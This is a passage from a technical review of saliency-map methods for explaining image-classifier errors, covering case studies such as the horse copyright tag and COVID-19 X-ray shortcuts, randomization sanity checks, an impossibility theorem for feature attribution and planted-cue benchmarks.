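Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *TSGB*, used a sharper kind of map to examine the same network, VGG-16. It had labelled a picture of a man "basketball" and a picture of a station "train", and the maps marked the man's sports clothes and the rails. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sports clothes often appeared with basketballs, and rails with trains, in the training pictures. This is plausible and would be easy to test by changing the man's shirt, but they offer only the maps as evidence. In two other pictures, the map spread into the background. They call these maps failures of their method. They then say the network must have used the background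 and count the maps as evidence that the method is faithful, but the same argument could excuse any map.

### Doctors and nurses

In a much stronger case, also from the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues retrained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The classifier did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair, which suggested that it was partly sorting people by gender.

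Selvaraju and colleagues could check this explanation without a map. If it was right, the errors should have included female doctors and male nurses, and the classifier did get several of each wrong. The training pictures should also have been unbalanced, and in fact 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Finally, a better balance should have improved the classifier. They added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained classifier reached 90% accuracy. Its maps now marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. For the "syringe" picture, by contrast, the map is the only evidence.

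The evidence in this case is still incomplete. A classifier that used only gender would have correctly classified 85.5% of the original training pictures, but only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was close to balanced, the first classifier's score of 82% means that it already used a good deal besides gender. The two test results also may not come from the same pictures, since Selvaraju and colleagues describe the set used for the 90% score as "more balanced".

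New training pictures change the clothes and settings as well as the gender ratio. The experiment therefore supports gender as a cause, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relied on faces and hair in particular. Someone could test that by editing only the hair in a photograph. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the imbalance without a map, although the map gave the researchers a reason to count.

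### The cat and dog that became an "airliner"

Selvaraju and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for a network they had fooled on purpose. They altered the pixels of a photograph of a cat and a dog, by amounts too small to see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and "tiger cat" ended at about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Yet the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat.

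This suggests that the network still responded to the animals after the alteration. Its late feature maps were active where the animals were, and the features that support "boxer" were active in the right place. So the network probably still encoded evidence for the correct answers, even though its output was wrong.

The "boxer" and "tiger cat" maps can't explain the wrong answer, though, because they don't show why the "airliner" score overtook the scores for those two classes. Explaining that would require a map for "airliner", or for the difference between the scores, and then a test of whether restoring the marked pixels brings back the original answer.

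The maps also don't show how much the two animal scores changed. Before the alteration, "boxer" was more probable than "tiger cat". Afterwards, "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as probable as "boxer", which under softmax means a lead of 8.7 in the class score. Both maps still look right, partly because rescaling them for display hides their strength. Selvaraju and colleagues present the result as robustness to adversarial noise. It is also a warning for anyone diagnosing errors, because the "boxer" map alone gives no hint that anything went wrong.

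### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns in each part of the picture and adds up the evidence. They were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

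Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the layers. It divides each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has a share of 6 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 4 and 2.

The maps marked the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

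When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This is better evidence than the doctor and nurse experiment provides, because only the tag changed, and both removing and adding it changed the classifier's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

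The Fisher vector classifier also relied on water to recognise boats. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", and the map for "boat" showed strong evidence against that class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to find such cues without inspecting thousands of maps by eye. It computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups those that look alike. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it produced four groups. The maps highlighted horses with riders in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

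The method then found that the convolutional network had also learned to use a cue, the padding around aeroplane photographs. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs these strips were mostly plain blue, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this cue when they earlier looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

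Since the method compares whole maps, it works best for cues that stay in roughly the same place, such as a tag in a corner. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up the map values for each kind of image segment, such as eyes, across a dataset, which should also catch cues that move around.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that this accuracy came from how the training data was collected. The teams had typically taken COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative X-rays from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120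 negative images, all from one American hospital, and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites.

DeGrave and colleagues measured the network's performance by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The gap persisted when they used simpler models, and when they counted images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

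The saliency maps suggested what the network had learned instead. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. Several of these features differ between the sources because the hospitals positioned patients and took X-rays differently.

To test the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size as a control, since any pasted patch might disturb a network. They also moved the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

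The odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, but the network still gave COVID-19 a probability of 98.8%. The letters strongly influenced the score but, unlike the tag on the horse pictures, did not decide the answer.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also frequently added or removed letters and altered the borders. This confirmed, without using saliency maps, that the images contained these cues, and showed that they also contained genuine signs of the disease that a model could learn.

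A test at another hospital might not have exposed the problem. Some cues, such as the patient's position, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network can rely on them and still do fairly well elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease. That estimate is less certain than the results of the swaps, because the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such cues.

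Other teams had used maps as reassurance about their networks. *A free web service for fast COVID-19 classification of chest X-Ray images* (2020) showed three maps per class and concluded that its network ignored letters on the images. *CovidAID* (2020) offered maps as an additional check against overfitting. Those networks may have been sound, but a few maps without suspicious regions are weak evidence of that, as the blue padding in the aeroplane pictures showed.

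A saliency map may also fail to reveal a cue that has no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each respond to a single image property, and found that sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If a network relied on sharpness, its map could well highlight the lungs and look convincing.

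According to *CLARiTy* (2025), Baltruschat and colleagues used Grad-CAM in 2019 to show that a network associated chest drains with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Chest drains treat pneumothorax, so such a network is partly finding patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a model that learned from images without class labels, such as CLIP. A spurious cue in that model can affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of LRP to search for such cues. Such a model has no class score to explain, so the variant explains the similarity the model computes between two pictures by dividing it among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

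CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks relied on a logo in the corner of both. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues built classifiers on each model to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They inserted a logo into every test picture so that it no longer helped to tell the classes apart. They also tested CLIP after removing the early feature maps that responded most to text.

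| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points when the logo was added, and no other model lost more than 0.6, which suggests that the logo did not just disturb the pictures in general. Removing the text features almost eliminated the loss, which is further evidence that the cause inferred from the maps was correct.

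Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example is less well supported. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. It wrongly detected the disease in 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from one source and in none from the other. The maps connected pairs of positive X-rays through text printed on both, which would explain the false alarms. But the sample is small, and they tested removing text features on the trucks but not on the X-rays.

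Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to map a cue that has no specific location. The factory-inspection model D2Neighbors detects defects by comparing each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products. Its saliency maps mostly marked the real defects, but also showed some unexplained brightness in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues split the contributions into coarse patterns and fine grain, and found that the background brightness came mostly from fine grain. This implied that the detector would do worse on smoother pictures. When they switched to a better resizing method, which removes fine grain, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures at the model's input largely solved the problem.

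### From a marked region to a cause

*Seeing Why* (November 2026) examined quantum and optical image classifiers. For leopards, a median of 89% of one model's net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border that covers 23% of the picture. The leopard pictures had a dark top row. Replacing the border with each picture's average brightness cut the model's accuracy on leopards to 10%, which showed that the model depended on the border. After the researchers trimmed the pictures and retrained the model, the border's share fell to 17% and the evidence moved to the body and legs. The retraining also added random crops, so the trimming may not account for the whole change.

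*Seeing Why* also describes a yellow biplane that a model labelled "leopard". The map marked a round emblem and the dark undercarriage, which the researchers say form a spotted yellow-and-black texture. They may be right, but the map showed only locations, and the researchers already knew the model's answer when they proposed spots. If the answer had been "wasp", the same map would have fit an explanation based on stripes or a yellow-and-black body. Painting over the emblem or turning the biplane blue would help decide between these explanations.

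Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers write about maps that exposed a real problem, such as a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag, and seldom about suspicious maps that led to no finding. The cases show that maps can lead researchers to real causes of failure. Measuring how often they do requires experiments in which researchers plant the cue themselves.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated pictures, argues that anyone who shows a user a saliency map is making a claim about causes and should test it. To pass the study's test, a map must beat the best trivial alternative under more than one way of altering the picture. No mapping method passed for one version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited frames real, but most of the same methods passed for another version. A method that works on one classifier may therefore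 fail on another.

The same study found that its detector relied on traces of how each source had processed its files. All the real photographs had passed through one service and all the synthetic ones through another, in both the training and test data. Removing one trace only made the detector rely on another. A developer who uses a map to find a cue and then removes that cue should therefore draw new maps after retraining and test those too.

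## Do the maps depend on what the classifier has learned?

A saliency map can help explain a classifier's mistake only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. If the map of the beach cow would look the same for a network that had learned nothing, its crisp outline of the cow is no evidence about the error. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this dependence, both of which destroy what a network has learned and then check whether its maps change.

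### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started with the layer that computes the class scores and worked back to the first layer, drawing new maps after each step. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps still match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining the relationship between pictures and labels, because the network trained on shuffled labels never learned it.

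The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They randomized its weights in 17 steps. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and ran the label test on these.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges.

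### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed substantially with random weights, and Grad-CAM's bright areas broke up into separate patches with shuffled labels. The 2023 review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is mixed. On Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by structural similarity, as those of the methods that failed. The conclusion that it passed therefore depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

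Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations. This weakens the Guided Grad-CAM maps that Selvaraju and colleagues used to explain VGG-16's mistakes, since an untrained network might well have produced the same fine lines in the "syringe" picture.

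For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the maps' values. With random weights in many of Inception v3's layers, both kinds of map still showed the outline of a small bird, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

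An invented example shows how both can be true. Take eight pixels of a digit, four black background pixels with the value 0 and four white stroke pixels with the value 1. Gradient times input gives:

| Pixel | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Four background pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke pixel 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Stroke pixel 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stroke pixel 3 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Stroke pixel 4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

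The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly 0 for the signed values and 0.76 for the absolute values. Anyone who displays absolute values sees the digit in both maps and learns almost nothing about the network. The digit is visible only because the formula multiplies by the picture. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a picture by two sets of random numbers. The results looked similar.

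Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the signs of the attributions are kept. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't apply to the many published maps that show only absolute values.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a fix. They compute gradient times input for every class. A positive value stays in a class's map only if no other class has a higher value at that pixel, and a negative value only if no other class has a lower one. With random gradients, every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes the map should be almost blank. The maps did become almost blank when they randomized any layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

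The repaired method passes because its map goes blank when the network has learned nothing, which doesn't establish that a trained network's map marks the right pixels. But the competition does remove pixels that support a rival class more strongly than the chosen one, and those pixels are a problem for anyone asking why the network chose one class over another.

### The comparison with an edge detector

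An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It has no access to a classifier or training data, so it can't explain any classifier's decision. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, above all those from guided backpropagation. An edge detector run on the beach photograph would trace the cow, and a person who expects the classifier to have relied on the cow could take that tracing as confirmation.

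A convolutional network can produce edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one layer, which slides a single 3 by 3 filter across a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where w holds the filter's nine weights and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. On a uniform area such as a clear sky, all nine values of a are the same, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes there. This is true for any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

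Even when a method passes the randomization test, its maps can still show edges. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad's maps change a lot as the weights become random, but end up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

### Does the result depend on the pictures?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that a map can stay the same for a good reason when a random network replaces the trained one. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight that digit, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. Any match between the maps is then due to the pictures and is not evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same effect.

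They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one would respond to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. They also put pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Given an espresso and a baboon, for example, the network had to name the espresso.

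Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its map for a random network was bright on both the espresso and the baboon, while its map for the trained network was bright only on the espresso. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation. They conclude that the randomization test, if run carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

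Their examples refute the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. But they don't show that its maps of ordinary photographs reveal what a classifier has learned. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map of a cow, that map can't be evidence of what the trained one learned, even if it is correct for both. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated a separate fault, that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" can be nearly identical.

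### Noise, and layers that stay intact

Later critics accept that a map should depend on the weights but object to scoring a method by how much its maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In the first, they replaced the 30 most salient regions of each picture, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did much worse than those three.

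Binder and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that noisy maps score better on the weight test. They prove that the expected structural similarity between two maps is smallest, in absolute value, when the maps are uncorrelated. A method that ignored the network and generated a new random map each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the test.

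The other reason is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a calm lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should be dark in a faithful map both before and after randomization. Areas with strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, if the stronger group activates a unit in that layer, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to that unit is at most about 3%.

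Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. The network had changed only partly, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

Five of the paper's six contributors helped invent LRP, a method that the weight test ranks low, so they were not neutral. But their argument about noise is a mathematical proof, so its validity doesn't depend on who made it. The blurring test is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, it creates unnatural pictures and its results vary with how the pictures are altered. They recommend using the weight test only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

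Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture to remove specks before comparing maps, and it randomizes the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of that gap.

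Their second version drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy of the map after − entropy before) / entropy before.

The entropy, calculated from a histogram of the map's values, is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. Hedström and colleagues ran this test on ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best in all four combinations, and no method's maps became as disordered as random ones, even when the whole network was randomized. They conclude that all ten methods fall short in absolute terms. This assumes that a random network should produce a random map, which is doubtful because even a random filter responds to edges.

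A pass therefore shows little. If a method always gives the same map for the same network and picture, a pass shows that its maps depend on the weights, at least for the networks and pictures tested. A method that draws new random specks each time can pass without using the network. In either case, a pass doesn't show that the bright regions influenced the score. A failure is more informative for someone diagnosing errors, because it means an untrained network would have given a similar map of the same photograph.

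### Equal probabilities, different gradients

Even a map that depends on the weights can depend on the wrong thing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add the same function g(x) to every class score without changing any probability:

exp(S(c) + g) / Σ exp(S(k) + g) = exp(g) exp(S(c)) / (exp(g) Σ exp(S(k))) = P(c)

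∂(S(c) + g)/∂x = ∂S(c)/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The first line shows that the factor exp(g) cancels, so the new classifier gives each picture the same label, with the same confidence, as the original classifier does. The second shows that its gradients differ from the original's by the gradient of g, which can be anything. If g is 50 times the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel will dominate the gradient map for every class, although it affects the classifier's answers no more than before.

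*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tested a change to VGG-19 that did not affect its output probabilities. The change strongly distorted Grad-CAM maps computed from the pre-softmax class scores, but maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

Switching to probabilities would bring back softmax saturation. The difference between two class scores avoids both problems, because subtracting S(cow) + g from S(seal) + g cancels g. This is another reason to map the difference when asking why a classifier preferred the wrong class.

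Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary classifier on purpose. Still, it is puzzling that gradient maps usually look sensible, because the probabilities don't require them to. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a classifier's scores also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained networks to make this model fit the real pictures better. The gradient maps became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the fit worse made the maps less structured.

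If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a gradient map for "cow" may partly show what cow photographs typically look like, rather than what separates cows from seals. Occlusion has the same ambiguity when it measures the drop in a class score, because covering a region may also change g. For tests that delete pixels, they therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the class score.

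### An impossibility theorem

Engineers often use maps to predict how a classifier would respond to a change, such as slightly more sand in the photograph. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods for making these maps can't guarantee better predictions than guessing.

The family consists of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, satisfy both.

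The simplest case is a score that depends on one feature, the amount of sand x. Completeness alone then fixes the contribution at f(x) − f(0) for a baseline without sand. Here are three invented classifiers, all evaluated at x = 2:

| Score | f(0) | f(2) | Contribution of sand | Effect of slightly more sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| f(x) = min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
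| f(x) = 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |

The contribution is 1 in all three cases, so one can't tell from it which classifier one has. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case by constructing a model with any given behaviour near the picture and any given value of the contribution. They do this by changing how the score varies somewhere between the picture and the baseline.

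The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its present value and that the baseline reaches outside the range of changes in question, as a black baseline usually does. The second is that the family of possible models contains the bent functions that the proof uses, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

Suppose that a user wants to decide between two behaviours, "more sand raises the score" and "more sand lowers it", from the contributions alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same for the second, both taken for the least favourable model. Under the two assumptions,

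specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the map is guaranteed to do better. In particular, a contribution of zero doesn't mean that the classifier ignores a feature. This matters for spurious cues, because someone who sees a dark patch over the sand might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the sand.

The theorem does not cover every case. For sufficiently small changes to a feature, the plain gradient is perfectly accurate, because it measures the effect of exactly those changes. All the common methods work on linear models. One can also skip the map, change the feature many times and run the classifier on each version. Assuming a limit on how fast the score can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with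 no false alarms.

The guarantee fails for the least favourable model, but the maps might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and used the maps to predict the effect of changing single pixels. All the methods they tried, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, performed close to random guessing. This is a harsh test, since nobody diagnoses an error from one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiment did not test whether maps do better on whole regions.

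*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result. Assigning credit to single features fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups of features, which favours explaining a photograph by regions such as "the sand" rather than by pixels.

### Maps that change while predictions hold

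A map can also vary between two pictures that look identical and get the same label. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace this to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes. For a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), they show that

change in the gradient map ≤ (largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × change in the picture,

where H″ is the curvature of H. If the curvature is large, an invisible change to the picture can produce a very different map.

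How a network is trained affects its saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to mislead it. The gradient maps became sparser, and they changed less when noise was added to the pictures. But they became less stable relative to the class scores, so a map could change a good deal while the scores hardly moved. On Fashion-MNIST, this measure of instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and smoothing the network's feature maps brought it down to 11.8. On CIFAR-10, smoothing barely helped. Adversarial training also made the network less accurate on normal pictures. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96% to 71%, and to 67% with smoothing.

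People can exploit such instability. Since at least 2019, researchers have shown that invisible changes to a picture can alter its saliency map without altering the prediction, and that developers can train a network to give misleading Grad-CAM maps. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) showed that invisible changes can also alter CLIP's maps without altering its predictions. For one altered picture, CLIP still answered "bench", but the map moved from the bench to the background.

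The averages are less dramatic than this example. On ImageNet, no probability changed by more than 0.004, and the overlap between the brightest areas before and after was 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical. For areas of equal size, an overlap of 0.5 means two thirds of the bright patches stayed bright. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so most of the bright area stayed in place.

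The maps in this study compare each patch token with the text, while CLIP's answer comes from a summary of the whole picture, so it is less surprising that one could change without the other. Deliberate manipulation is a minor worry for someone examining their own classifier on their own photographs, but it matters more when the model or the pictures come from someone who benefits from a reassuring map.

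### Maps for one concept that pick up another

Vision-language models add another problem because users can ask for a map of anything they can name, including things that aren't in the picture. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that highlight a dog when the prompt is "cat" and the picture contains no cat, and attributes this to the way models such as CLIP represent words.

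CLIP turns each text into a vector of length 1, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the cosine is not zero, the vector for "cat" contains a part that points in the direction of "dog":

cat = cos θ × dog + remainder.

Suppose that a saliency method is linear in the text vector, so that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps. Then

map(cat) = cos θ × map(dog) + map(remainder).

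The "cat" map thus contains a faint copy of the "dog" map. Bilgiç and colleagues computed the similarity for every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The average was 0.59 and the lowest 0.10, so every name shares something with every other. (The highest was 1.00, probably because ImageNet uses a few names twice, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.)

Many methods are only approximately linear, and the remainder's map can cancel or outweigh the copy, so an average similarity of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of a typical map is wrong. But the copy can still mislead someone diagnosing an error. If CLIP labels the beach cow "seal" and the map for "cow" is bright on the animal, the brightness may come partly from what "cow" shares with "seal". In that case, it is weak evidence that the model recognised a cow.

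To remedy this, Bilgiç and colleagues subtract from the text vector whatever it shares with a list of distracting concepts, and draw the map from the rest. The user has to guess the distractors, but when a picture is misclassified, the most obvious one is the wrong label. Subtracting the "cow" map from the "seal" map also helps. If the method is linear, this cancels any component the two text vectors share.

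## Do the maps point to the cause when the cause is known?

A map can depend on a classifier's weights and still mark the wrong region. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know which region the map should mark. They can plant a cue in the training pictures, confirm that the network relies on it and then check whether the maps mark it. They can also use pictures in which an expert has outlined the region that matters, such as a tumour. An outline is weaker evidence than a planted cue because it shows what the classifier should use, which may differ from what it does use.

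### Planted backgrounds, tags and blur

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they tested the network on skies and bamboo forests without animals, it told the two apart 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

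They then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map, bright on the whole background and dark on the animal. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and almost 0 for a map of random noise. The plain gradient scored 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.70, so these maps marked the background to a fair degree.

A second comparison gave higher scores, between 0.78 and 0.98, but it is easier to pass. Here the ideal map was the method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's outline blanked out. An edge detector would probably score well too, because it traces the same bamboo whether or not a dog stands in front of it. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a picture, scored 0.98 on this comparison and 0.075 on the first, so the choice of ideal map affects the score more than the choice of method does.

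In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. They then drew maps of these pictures for a network trained on the wrong labels and for one trained on the right labels. The two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. A developer who suspects that a training picture has the wrong label will therefore learn little from its map.

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other pictures made the network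 assign more than 85% of them to that class. For the control networks, the figure was below 10%.

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, again measured by structural similarity:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, X-ray with a tag: map against the tag's outline | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
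| Control network, X-ray with a tag: map against the tag's outline | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| X-ray without a tag: one network's map against the other's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

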